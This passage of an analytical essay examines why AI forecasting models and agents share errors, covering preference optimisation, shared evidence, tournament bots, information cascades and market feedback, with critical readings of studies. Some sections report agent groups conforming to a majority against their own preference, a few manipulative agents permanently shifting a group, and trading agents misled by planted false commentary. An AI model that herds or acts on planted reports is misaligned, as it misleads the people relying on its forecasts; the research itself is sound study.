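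So the data are consistent with models inheriting assumptions from their training text, but they do not rule out other causes. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different collections of text and compare their forecasts. That would be expensive at the scale of a leading model, but a smaller experiment might show whether removing optimistic technology journalism, for example, makes a model less optimistic about technology.

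### Companies, architectures and accuracy

Exam questions allow a much larger comparison of models. Kim and colleagues found that models on two public leaderboards often chose the same wrong answers. They then used regression, which estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others constant, to find which pairs agreed most.

On HELM, the leaderboard with 71 models, a pair's agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company. Accuracy mattered more. Predicted agreement between two models from different companies was 60% if both had average accuracy and 74% if both were one standard deviation above average. On the other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8, while a one-standard-deviation increase in both models' accuracy added 5.

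In the résumé-rating task, whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference, but more accurate models again had more strongly correlated errors. The correlation was 0.65 for models of average accuracy and a predicted 0.74 for models one standard deviation more accurate. Across the three datasets, the factors that Kim and colleagues considered explained between 34% and 61% of the differences between pairs of models.

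These are associations, and the one with "same company" could have several causes at once. Two models from one company may share training text, tuning methods and even part of their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model and its Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer on 97% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, as we'd expect if Meta had built the vision model on top of the 70B. A regression cannot separate these causes, because companies rarely change one without changing the others.

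Zinner's finding that company had almost no relation to which models failed together is compatible with this, because the two studies measured different things. Zinner measured whether models missed the same questions, after adjusting for difficulty. Kim and colleagues measured which wrong answer the models chose when both had missed a question. Models from one company could miss the same questions about as often as models from different companies do, and still tend to choose the same wrong answers.

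The link with accuracy is harder to interpret. Better training may lead models to learn the same patterns in the world, including misleading ones. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that different models represent text internally in similar ways, which could be part of the explanation. But tempting wrong answers and mistakes in the answer key may also account for a larger share of the questions that accurate models miss. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may choose those for that reason. Accurate models also tend to be recent, and recent models may have learned from one another's output.

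The result gives people choosing forecasters a reason not to assume that the top few models on a leaderboard will vary just because they have different makers. But it doesn't show that progress in AI makes shared forecasting errors worse. As models improve, they could make fewer mistakes overall while sharing a larger proportion of those that remain, and the average of their forecasts might still become more accurate.

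### Preference optimisation

Developers first train a language model to continue text. To turn it into an assistant, they usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. They then often use preference optimisation, which trains it on comparisons between answers to favour those that people choose or a reward model scores higher.

Begin and colleagues studied a common form called direct preference optimisation. It increases the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. In theory, the best balance between these aims is

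new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

where the reward measures how strongly the preferences favour an answer, and a smaller β lets the model move further. Suppose a model starts by giving answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the reward for A is higher by 2β. Tuning multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 92%. Two separate runs of the model would have given the same answer 52% of the time before tuning, and would do so 85% of the time afterwards.

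Two companies' models would also become more alike if both companies' preferences favoured A, but would move apart if the second company's preferences favoured B. The mathematics therefore implies that preference optimisation can make a model agree with itself more often, but that its effect on agreement between different companies' models depends on how similar the companies' preferences are.

Begin and colleagues measured agreement on TruthfulQA by showing a model a question with the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. They recorded whether each run was right or wrong on 50 questions, calculated the correlation between runs, and repeated this in three trials. They first compared four small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B. The average error correlation was 0.68 between two runs of the same model, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral,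 and 0.40 between runs of different models.

To find out what preference optimisation contributed, they tested Tulu 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI has released versions from successive stages of training. They also tested two Princeton models that differ only in whether they went through preference optimisation.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
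|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |
| Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% | 59% |

The Tulu comparison is the more convincing of the two, because before preference optimisation the Princeton model was right only 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A model that is mostly guessing makes different errors from run to run, so part of the jump to 0.64 may come from the model starting to give consistent answers. Begin and colleagues also treat the Tulu figures as their main estimates.

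The reported confidence intervals are too narrow because they use a multiplier of 1.96, which suits large samples. With only three trials, the multiplier should be about 4.3. The wider intervals still leave a clear gap between the two stages for both sizes of Tulu, so chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain the increase. A final stage of training, which rewarded the smaller Tulu model for answers that a program could check, raised the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.83.

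The experiment doesn't control for the amount of training. It compares models that have had preference optimisation with models that stopped earlier. The same amount of extra supervised fine-tuning might also have made the answers more consistent.

### Repeating oneself and agreeing with others

Begin and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation is the main cause of monoculture among language models. However, their training comparison measures only how closely runs of one model resemble each other, and that similarity can rise a great deal without different companies' models becoming more alike.

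Suppose two companies' models each tend towards the wrong answer on 30% of questions, and the two sets of questions are unrelated. Before tuning, each model gives the answer it tends towards on 80% of runs, so two runs of the same model have an error correlation of 0.32. If tuning raises that share to 95% of runs, the correlation rises to 0.78 and the model's accuracy rises from 62% to 68%. The error correlation between the two companies' models stays at zero.

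Another result in the same paper supports this reading. The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is, without changing what the model has learned. When Begin and colleagues lowered the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.0 to 0.3, the correlation between its runs rose from 0.54 to 0.85, while its accuracy hardly changed. That is a larger increase than preference optimisation produced in either Tulu model. They argue that temperature isn't the main cause, because even at 1.0 the runs were more alike than runs of different models. That is true, but the effect of lowering the temperature still shows that the measure responds strongly to randomness alone.

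Randomness also affects the comparison between companies, but in the opposite direction. Even if two different models had identical tendencies, their runs would differ by chance and correlate at about 0.68 instead of 1. Dividing the observed 0.40 by 0.68 gives about 0.59, a rough estimate of how closely the four models' underlying tendencies are related. This figure is more relevant for an ensemble that averages many runs of each model. Some of the resemblance will come from questions that are hard for every model.

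A rise in the correlation between different companies' models after tuning could therefore mean that preferences had pushed the models towards the same answers, or that less randomness had exposed an existing similarity. Begin and colleagues do not report correlations between different developers' models before and after preference optimisation, so their data cannot show whether either happened.

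The choice of questions adds to the uncertainty, because TruthfulQA's focus on popular misconceptions may inflate the correlations. Begin and colleagues argue that a difference between two stages of the same model must still come from the tuning. Their argument reasonably supports the direction of the effect on these questions, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on forecasts, where the model must give a probability and the answer does not yet exist. Scoring answers as right or wrong also hides changes in confidence, since a model that moves from 55% to 95% still chooses the same answer.

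Schwarz wonders whether pressure against overconfidence during preference optimisation makes models reluctant to state conclusions that their evidence supports. Spiro suggests that preference optimisation may give different companies' models similar habits of calibration. It could also contribute to the lean towards Yes if people prefer agreeable answers. These are conjectures, because neither author compared forecasts from before and after tuning.

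A better test would take open models from several developers, before and after tuning, and ask them about events that had not yet happened. Researchers would run each model many times and average its forecasts, so that they did not mistake randomness within a model for a difference between models. They would then check whether the misjudgements of different developers' models were more alike after tuning. Until someone runs this test, the analyst with three models has good reason to expect ten runs of one model to repeat the same mistake, but much weaker grounds for blaming preference optimisation when all three predict that the central bank will cut rates.

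## Shared evidence and shared pipelines

The analyst's three models may also agree because they read the same articles before answering. Suppose each model starts from even odds, finds one reason to expect a rate cut and forecasts 70%. If they all found the same reason, the right combined forecast is still 70%. If they found three independent reasons, each multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the right combined forecast is about 93%. The three forecasts are the same in both cases, so the analyst needs to know what the models read.

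### Where the inputs overlap

Every agent starts from the same question. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), by Li, Tao and colleagues, three agents forecast whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 on 28 November 2025. The agents had partly different documents, but all three knew that Google had released it ten days earlier. They took "on" to mean "by" and gave probabilities between 93% and 97%, then corrected themselves after reading one another's reasoning. All three ran the same model, so a different model might have read the question correctly. Background text can mislead agents in the same way. If the text describes a rate cut as widely expected, every agent reads that before it searches.

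Agents may also share a search service. Another question in the experiment was whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $4,600 between 29 September and 5 October. Each agent had some documents that the others lacked, but all the documents came from one search service, and the highest price in them was $4,591.44. The agents' first forecasts were 1%, 3% and 8%, and the question resolved Yes. Giving agents different results from the same search doesn't give them facts that the search missed. Using two search services may not help if both return copies of the same news agency report.

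Some agents also receive a market price or a community forecast. Suppose three agents would have forecast 50%, 60% and 70%, but each moves halfway towards a market price of 80%, giving 65%, 70% and 75%. The forecasts are now half as far apart, and all three include half of any error in the price. If the agents trade on that market, the price may also reflect their own earlier forecasts. Tournament organisers can prevent some of this. According to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots so that the bots could not copy them.

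Agents are often prompted to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar past events. In a survey described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, 40% of the top 15 winners said they calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. But a base rate depends on the choice of which past events count as similar. If three agents all use the central bank's last ten decisions, they will share an error whenever those decisions are a poor guide to the next one.

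The rule for combining repeated runs can hide disagreement. If two agents each take the median of five model runs, and only one run in each set finds a decisive fact, both agents will discard that run's forecast. Caps on extreme forecasts have a more superficial effect, making agents look more alike than they are. Under a shared cap of 95%, two agents that would have forecast 96% and 99.9% both report 95%.

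### Recipes of tournament winners

The winners of Metaculus's bot tournaments have published enough about their methods to compare them. Pgodzinai, the best bot of late 2024, took three forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4o and five from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the other six. Panshul42, which won in the second quarter of 2025, combined three runs of OpenAI models with two of Claude Sonnet. A later entrant, nostreambot, borrowed Panshul42's method for smoothing numerical forecasts. Its maker also added Grok because Grok's errors were less correlated with those of the other models.

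Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covers the autumn 2025 tournament. Of the 39 developers who replied, 29 had won prizes. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 34 of the 39 used one of the most capable models available. Two common search setups among winners were AskNews with Perplexity and a custom web scraper, and AskNews with Exa and OpenAI's web search. Winners used an average of 1.75 research sources, and the others used one.

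Developers' bots may resemble one another partly because they started from the same code. Metaculus gives entrants a template bot, and in a discussion of the late 2024 results, someone replying on its behalf said that many people had probably built on it. By Metaculus's count, more than a third of the 173 entrants in spring 2026 were its own bots, which share a prompt. Averaging every entrant's forecasts would therefore give a lot of weight to one organisation's choices.

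The survey doesn't show how much these similarities matter, because it relies on developers' descriptions of their own bots and doesn't measure whether bots with similar designs make similar errors. The number of research sources a bot used had a correlation of 0.42 with its score, but developers who add sources may also put more work into everything else. No single search service gave a consistent advantage over three seasons, which suggests that bots can do well without AskNews and that developers could try something different with little loss in performance.

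### Separating the model from the evidence

To find out whether models or evidence cause agents to err together, researchers can vary each separately. They would forecast the same questions with pairs of agents that have the same model or different models, and the same evidence or different evidence. The following misjudgement correlations are invented to show how to read the results:

| | Same evidence | Different evidence |
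|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Different models | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In this example, changing the evidence lowers the correlation by 0.4 and changing the model lowers it by 0.2, so shared evidence is the larger problem. The remaining 0.2 must come from something that neither change removed, such as the question wording, the prompt or an assumption both models learned in training.

The two causes can also overlap. If the bottom right figure were 0.35, changing both would have less effect than the two separate changes added together. This would happen if some mistakes arose only when a particular model read a particular article, because changing either the model or the article would remove them.

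A fair test must hold the prompt and the amount of evidence constant. If agents with the same evidence receive three articles each and agents with different evidence receive only one each, the comparison mixes the effect of overlap with the effect of having less evidence. Outcome noise is less of a problem because all four kinds of pair answer the same questions, so the noise cancels when we compare the pairs' covariances.

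Most published studies fill only one or two of these cells. Begin and colleagues ran the same model repeatedly on the same input. Schoenegger and colleagues, Spiro, and Aitchison and colleagues gave different models the same input. Metaculus did much the same with 42 of its bots in one tournament, though the bots' research sometimes differed. These designs are good for comparing models, but they can't show how much of the models' agreement comes from the input they share.

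Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, filled all four cells. They used 202 questions from Metaculus's second-quarter tournament of 2025 and groups of three agents, running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini condensed Metaculus users' comments on each question into three separate pieces of information. Agents in a group either all received the three pieces or received one each. These are the Brier scores of each kind of group's median forecast, before the agents saw one another's answers:

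| | Same evidence | Different evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.171 | 0.169 |
| Different models | 0.162 | 0.153 |

The most varied groups had the best score, but the study gives little reason to think variety was the cause. Schneider and Schramm tested whether scores changed after the agents read one another's forecasts. They did not test whether the four initial scores differed, and they report no error correlations. In the same-model condition, each model handled only a third of the questions, and the Gemini groups scored much worse on their third than the other groups did on theirs. In a mixed group, forecasts from GPT-5 and Claude can outweigh Gemini's, which could explain the better score even if the models' errors overlap heavily.

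The evidence was also weaker than the design required. Agents with all three pieces of information did not forecast significantly better than agents with one or none. The same summariser produced the pieces from the same comment threads, and every agent's prompt included an instruction to favour the status quo. Schneider and Schramm have published their data, so other researchers could calculate the missing correlations without rerunning any model.

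### Giving each agent its own evidence

Xu and colleagues write in their August 2026 survey that giving agents unique evidence avoids herding, in which agents converge on one another's answers. Li, Tao and colleagues tested this on 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. They collected up to 30 documents per question and ranked them by how well their words matched the question. Three agents running GPT-5.4-mini all received the top half, and the researchers divided the rest among them. With 30 documents, each agent read 15 shared documents and 5 that only it received. Each agent made a forecast, read the others' probabilities and reasons, then forecast again. The researchers gave more extreme forecasts more weight in the final figure.

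In one case, exchanging reasons helped three agents forecast whether buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a sale of the cryptocurrency Monad. Two agents had read about record demand and gave 97% and 93%. The third had a page from the exchange Coinbase showing commitments of about $276 million, and gave 1%. The median of these forecasts was 93%, but after the agents exchanged reasons, all three gave 1%, which was right.

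Giving agents private documents reduced herding only when the documents were assigned by relevance. When every agent had all the documents, the variance between their forecasts fell by about 90% after the exchange. With private documents assigned by relevance, it fell by 73%. When Li and colleagues chose the shared and private documents at random, it again fell by about 90%, even though each agent still had evidence that the others lacked.

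Li and colleagues suggest that agents keep their original forecasts when their private evidence is strong. This is hard to reconcile with the results of the random split, which should give agents stronger private evidence than sorting by relevance does, because sorting puts the most relevant documents in the shared half. Convergence is not always a bad sign, since the agents in the Monad example converged because two of them gained new information.

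The effect on accuracy is small. The system had a Brier score of 0.178 with private documents and 0.193 when the agents shared everything. However, Li and colleagues also report that the version with private documents averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009, which reduces the advantage to 0.004. Two other models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout, also improved after exchanging reasons, but the paper does not give their scores with fully shared evidence.

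The questions were also an imperfect test of forecasting. Li and colleagues meant to exclude documents published after each question resolved, but one agent cited a Polymarket page that already showed the answer. The documents did not reliably help. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.201 without any documents and 0.216 when a single agent read them all and reasoned step by step. The experiment may be a better test of finding the right fact in a pile of text than of weighing evidence about an uncertain future.

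### Changing the evidence or the model

Neither of those experiments shows whether an analyst should look for new evidence or a new model. Zinner compared the two changes directly, though not on forecasts. In both tests, replacing a model with a fixed alternative made failures less related than varying the source of the evidence did, which was the opposite of the prediction. The confidence intervals excluded zero. The estimated advantage was about three times as large in one test as in the other, so its size may depend heavily on the task.

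Each replacement changed the whole service through which Zinner reached a model, so we can't attribute the result to different training alone. Still, it is a reason not to assume that new evidence is always the better remedy, since another article won't help much if a model misreads whatever it receives. In Schneider and Schramm's scores, changing the models also helped more than changing the evidence. Compared with a group that used the same model and the same evidence, different models improved the score by 0.009 and different evidence improved it by 0.002, but both improvements could be due to chance.

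Shared evidence may matter most for the rare cases in which every model fails. Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, asked eight AI systems to repair corrupted records. Sometimes all eight received the same corruption, and sometimes each received its own from the same pool. The average failure rate was almost the same, 59.9% with shared corruption and 59.2% with separate corruption. But all eight failed on 7.0% of the records with shared corruption, compared with 4.6% with separate corruption. The study did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result, and repairing records is a very different task from forecasting.

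### The cost of knowing less

Splitting evidence among agents loses information even when it works as intended. The three agents with independent reasons for a rate cut would each forecast 93% if they had read everything. With one reason each, they forecast 70%, so their average is also 70%. To recover the lost information, they must share their reasons or use a combining rule that accounts for their separate evidence. In Li and colleagues' experiment, agents that exchanged probabilities without reasons scored 0.211, slightly worse than the 0.206 they scored with no exchange.

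The variance formula shows how much individual accuracy agents can lose before splitting the evidence stops improving their average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that splitting lowers the correlation between three agents' misjudgements from 0.8 to 0.3. If each agent's accuracy stayed the same, the variance of their average would fall by 38%. Splitting therefore improves the average only if it raises the variance of each agent's misjudgements by less than about 63%. With ten agents and the same correlations, the limit would be about 120%, but each agent would also have much less to read if they divided the same documents.

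Li and colleagues offer a formula for the effect of sharing. If w is the shared proportion of the evidence, and shared and private evidence contribute errors of equal variance, then

error correlation = w²/[w² + (1 − w)²]

The formula gives 1 when the agents share everything, 0.5 when they share half and 0 when they share nothing. A value of 0 is implausible for three copies of one model, which would bring the same habits to whatever they read. The formula also leaves out the number of documents each agent has, so it misses the main drawback of splitting the documents, which is that each agent has fewer to read.

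Li and colleagues argue that the best proportion of shared documents is in the middle, because agents need some common ground to understand one another's reasons. Their system scored 0.191 when the agents shared 30% of the documents, 0.178 at 50% and 0.193 at 100%. The standard deviation between runs was 0.009, so these scores don't show where the best proportion lies. It probably varies by question. An agent that reads only about falling inflation may miss why a central bank is worried, while an agent with thirty articles may overlook the one that mentions the reason.

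## How models come to confirm one another

Suppose three models all predict a rate cut. Each model is right 80% of the time, whether or not a cut is coming, and the analyst using them thought both outcomes equally likely beforehand. If the models' errors are independent, the probability that all three predict a cut is 0.8³ = 0.512 when one is coming and 0.2³ = 0.008 when it isn't. The analyst should then put the probability of a cut at 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008), or 98.5%. If the models always give the same answer, the second and third add no information, and the probability is 80%, the same as with one model.

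Suppose the models always give the same answer on half of all questions and answer independently on the other half, and the analyst can't tell which kind of question she has asked. The probability that all three answer yes is 0.656 when a cut is coming and 0.104 when it isn't, so if all three answer yes, the probability of a cut is 86%. The second and third models raise that probability by about two thirds less than they would if all three always answered independently.

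The same calculation gives these probabilities of a cut when every model says yes:

| Number of models | Always independent | Shared judgement half the time | Always a shared judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 86% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 80% |

When the models share a judgement half the time, ten unanimous models are weaker evidence than three. Ten independent models would all be right only 11% of the time, so unanimity among ten suggests that they shared a judgement on this question. Three yes answers raise the probability of a shared judgement from 50% to 66%, and ten raise it to 90%. A vote of nine to one would be far better evidence of a cut, because in this example a single dissenter proves that the models judged independently. With real models, nine could share a judgement while the tenth differs. Even so, an analyst who suspects a shared judgement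 has little reason to be more confident because more models agree.

### Agreement and the assumption in doubt

Philosophers of science have argued about this problem for decades. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins defended studying a population with several simplified models, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Each model is false in some respect, but if models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

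Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models doesn't show that their shared conclusion is true. If we knew that at least one of the models was true, anything they all implied would also be true. But if every model is false, their agreement may reflect something they have in common rather than a fact about the world. Levins replied that comparing models can still show which conclusions follow from their common core and which depend on their simplifications. The core itself needs other evidence.

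Agreement among models therefore reduces only doubts about assumptions on which they differ. If the analyst's three models make different assumptions about unemployment and all predict a rate cut, she has some reason to think that the prediction doesn't depend on what happens to unemployment. But if all three assume that inflation will keep falling, their agreement gives her no reason to believe that it will.

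In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker examined arguments for trusting predictions on which climate models agree. She concluded that these arguments did not show that agreement among the models of the time made an interesting prediction likely to be true, or justified much more confidence in it. Her conclusion concerns agreement alone, not the support a prediction may get from physics and observations. Agreement among AI forecasters is harder to assess, because a language model may rely on a premise that appears nowhere in its explanation, whereas climate scientists can inspect their models' equations.

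In Astral Codex Ten's test, FutureSearch's agent gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and called this an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". Its forecast may apply only to a future in which AI does not greatly speed up medical research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of such a speed-up, and a 40% chance that the rate of colds would then halve. If 7% is right for the other futures, the overall probability is about 17%. If Preseen's agent made the same assumption, its 8.8% would become about 18%. Both forecasts would be more than 9 points too low, and the 1.8-point gap between them would not reveal the error.

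The agents may also have agreed because they were right. FutureSearch's agent gave good reasons for pessimism, such as the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and people's reluctance to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. The human forecaster's estimate of 5 to 10% adds some support because she did not have the same training, although she could have made the same assumption about AI. Her range also depended on an ambiguity in the question's wording, which the two agents might have resolved the same way.

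Alexander was less willing to trust the agents when he asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. FutureSearch's agent gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. He suspected that AI forecasters are not good at predicting such unusual events, and he noted that AI experts had previously predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. He also admitted that he was rejecting the forecasts the first time they challenged his views. His suspicion is reasonable but hard to test. If both agents are poor at forecasting unprecedented events, they could agree closely and both be wrong.

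### Agents that read one another's forecasts

Agreement can also spread from one forecaster to another. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. Economists call the result an information cascade.

Suppose forecasters answer yes or no in turn, after seeing all the earlier answers. Each also has private evidence that points to the correct answer 70% of the time. The first forecaster follows her evidence. If the second forecaster's evidence conflicts with the first answer, the two cancel out, and we can assume he follows his own. But if the first two both say yes, the third should say yes even if her own evidence points to no, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The others then can't tell from her answer what her evidence was, so the fourth forecaster and everyone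 after him are in the same position she was.

The first two forecasters are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. If they disagree, their answers cancel and the next two start over. The group therefore has about a 16% chance of settling on the wrong answer (0.09/(0.49 + 0.09)), no matter how many forecasters join. A majority vote among 101 forecasters who could not see one another's answers would almost never be wrong.

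Forecasting agents usually give probabilities, which reveal more of their evidence than a yes or no, so they can avoid this kind of cascade. They can still count the same evidence twice. Suppose the first agent's evidence supports 70%. The second agent has separate evidence of equal strength, combines it with the first forecast and correctly gives 84%. A third agent has equally strong evidence against the event, which cancels one of the other two pieces, so it should return to 70%. But if it treats the 70% and the 84% as independent forecasts, it will count the first agent's evidence twice and give 84%. Anyone reading the three forecasts would see support rise to 84% and stay there, although the last piece of evidence pointed the other way.

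Language models may also follow a majority that carries no information. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, simulated groups of agents that chose between two meaningless options, the letters k and z. All the agents in a group ran the same model. One at a time, agents saw the others' current choices and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. Science Advances has since published the work, according to ScienceAlert.

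For nine of the ten models, a simple formula described how often an agent chose the first option:

probability of choosing the first option = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60% of the group supports an option and β is 3, an agent chooses that option 77% of the time. Once support reaches 77%, an agent chooses it 96% of the time, so a small initial lead grows until nearly all agents agree. When β is below 1, the lead shrinks instead.

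Groups of 50 Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while groups of Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. More capable models could generally keep larger groups in agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the limit on group size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, the largest group they tested.

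Neither letter was correct, so following the majority was not a mistake and might have been sensible. The experiment shows that agreement can arise without evidence, but it doesn't show how far agents would abandon good evidence to agree with others. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. De Marzo and colleagues used letters because agents strongly preferred "Yes" to "No" when those words were the options. That preference could affect groups of agents that discuss yes-or-no questions, although choosing a label is not the same as estimating a probability.

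*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, gave agents options between which they already had a preference. It used nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, and changed βm in the formula to β(m + h), where h is a bias towards one opinion. When 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided on whether to classify people by self-identified gender or biological sex, they consistently moved towards self-identified gender. When 90% of them started on the side of biological sex, virtually every run ended there. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, by contrast, the agents always returned to renewable energy.

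The formula explains how a group can stay at a position its members would not otherwise choose. Suppose β is 3 and h is 0.4. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses its preferred opinion 92% of the time. But if 95% of the group supports the other opinion, the agent chooses its preferred one only about 5% of the time, so the majority stays near 95%. Asking one agent at a time would not reveal this risk.

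De Marzo and colleagues found that Gemma groups could become stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. They also warn that small numbers of manipulative agents can permanently shift a group, but in their main example, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined a group of 50.

These experiments measured departures from a model's own preference, not from the truth, and the agents had only one another's opinions to go on. Agents with evidence can behave differently. In the experiment on forecasting the Monad sale, two agents abandoned a confident majority view after reading the third agent's evidence. Agents in controlled experiments have thus converged both with and without good reason, but we don't yet know how often forecasting agents in everyday use read one another's published forecasts and treat them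 as separate evidence.

### Prices that agents help to set

Agents that never read one another's forecasts can still influence one another through a market price. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance of a rate cut, but the price on a prediction market implies 80%. Agents that move halfway towards the price will forecast 70%, and if they do most of the trading, the price will fall to 70% too. If they return to the evidence before their next forecast, they will give 65%, and the price will keep falling towards 60%. But if they start from their own saved forecast, it will already match the price, so the forecast and the price will both stay at 70%. Half of the market's original error will remain, and the market price will appear to confirm the agents' forecast.

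The conditions for such a loop already exist. The trader who made almost $2 million on Kalshi told Alexander that other people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him for the remaining profits. Competition might correct prices faster if the agents make different mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites studies in which language models' stock-price predictions moved together and in which giving agents the same prompts concentrated their trades. But correlated trades are only part of the loop. To observe all of it, researchers would have to show that agents moved a real price and then became more confident because it had moved.

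In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues at MIT and Harvard simulated a market in which language models trade. They first asked seven models how they would trade in 64 scenarios that varied the asset's price, its true value, recent price movements and analysts' views. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that the gap between price and value could explain, then correlated what remained across models. The correlation was higher between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

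This first result is weaker than it looks. The 21 pairs come from seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs, but the statistical test treats the pairs as independent. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so at most four pairs could have shared a company, too few to support the paper's conclusion that using models from more providers would not address the main cause. Some of the remaining correlation could also come from sensible reactions to the same information. If analysts report good news and several models buy, they may all be right to do so. More capable models may respond to such information more consistently, which would raise their correlation without adding shared mistakes.

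In the second experiment, agents running one model traded a single asset for 100 rounds alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The agents saw a somewhat noisy estimate of that value, along with recent prices and their own holdings. The price rose when they bought more than they sold. With each of the three models Ross and colleagues tested, the price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced random traders. When agents made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Similar traders with good information therefore improved the market. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, left the largest gap because it traded more cautiously.

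The third experiment added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's prompt in each round. When the commentary was mixed, every trade moved the price towards the true value. When all eight pieces claimed that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower one, the average gap between the price and the true value grew with the share of language models. In a market of only language models, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 68% of Gemini's trades, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's moved the price in the right direction.

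Once the agents believed the commentary, large errors were almost inevitable, since a price that matched the false estimate would be wrong by roughly a quarter of the asset's value. The experiment shows what happens when every trader accepts the same false report, but not how much of the error came from using the same model, because Ross and colleagues never mixed models in one market or gave different agents different commentary. With three models and three runs per condition, it also provides little evidence that more capable models are more dangerous. The researchers supplied the false reports themselves, so the simulation did not include a full loop in which agents write commentary that other agents later read.

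Financial authorities have issued similar warnings. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and amplify shocks. In December 2025 scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, published a report on what could happen as institutions adopted similar models. According to Ross and colleagues' summary, the institutions' behaviour could become more uniform, harder to supervise and more dependent on unreliable outputs. These warnings describe possible risks, not cases in which language models have already destabilised a market.

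Ross and colleagues cite the 2010 Flash Crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, as an example of algorithms with similar rules acting together. The crash happened long before language models traded, and one large automated selling programme played a central part, so it is weak evidence about agents that share assumptions.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2026), told a conference on AI and systemic risk in June 2026 that previous work had emphasised the danger of more correlated trading. In their own experiments, however, published in 2025, they repeated classic laboratory studies of herding, using language models in place of people. The models relied more on their private information than the human participants had, and followed market trends less. They did herd when the researchers instructed them to maximise profit and following others was the best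 strategy. How closely agents follow a market may therefore depend on their instructions as well as on the model.

### Models trained on other models' output

Models can also influence one another through training. A company may train its next model on AI-written articles that describe a rate cut as likely. The new model may then repeat that view, even if the articles don't identify the model that wrote them.

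Suppose one model in an ensemble overestimates the probability of a certain kind of event by 10 percentage points and another by 4. Each model's developer then retrains it on a mixture that is half original data and half the pooled output of both models. If the errors blend in proportion, the models will now overestimate by 8.5 and 5.5 points. The gap between them has halved, but their average is still 7 points too high. An analyst who uses disagreement as a measure of uncertainty would become more confident even though the forecast had not improved.

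In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) tested this kind of exchange on small models. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on science questions and another on school mathematics, and trained both on text from the same collection of books. They then retrained both copies repeatedly, either on the original data alone or on a mixture that included text generated by both copies.

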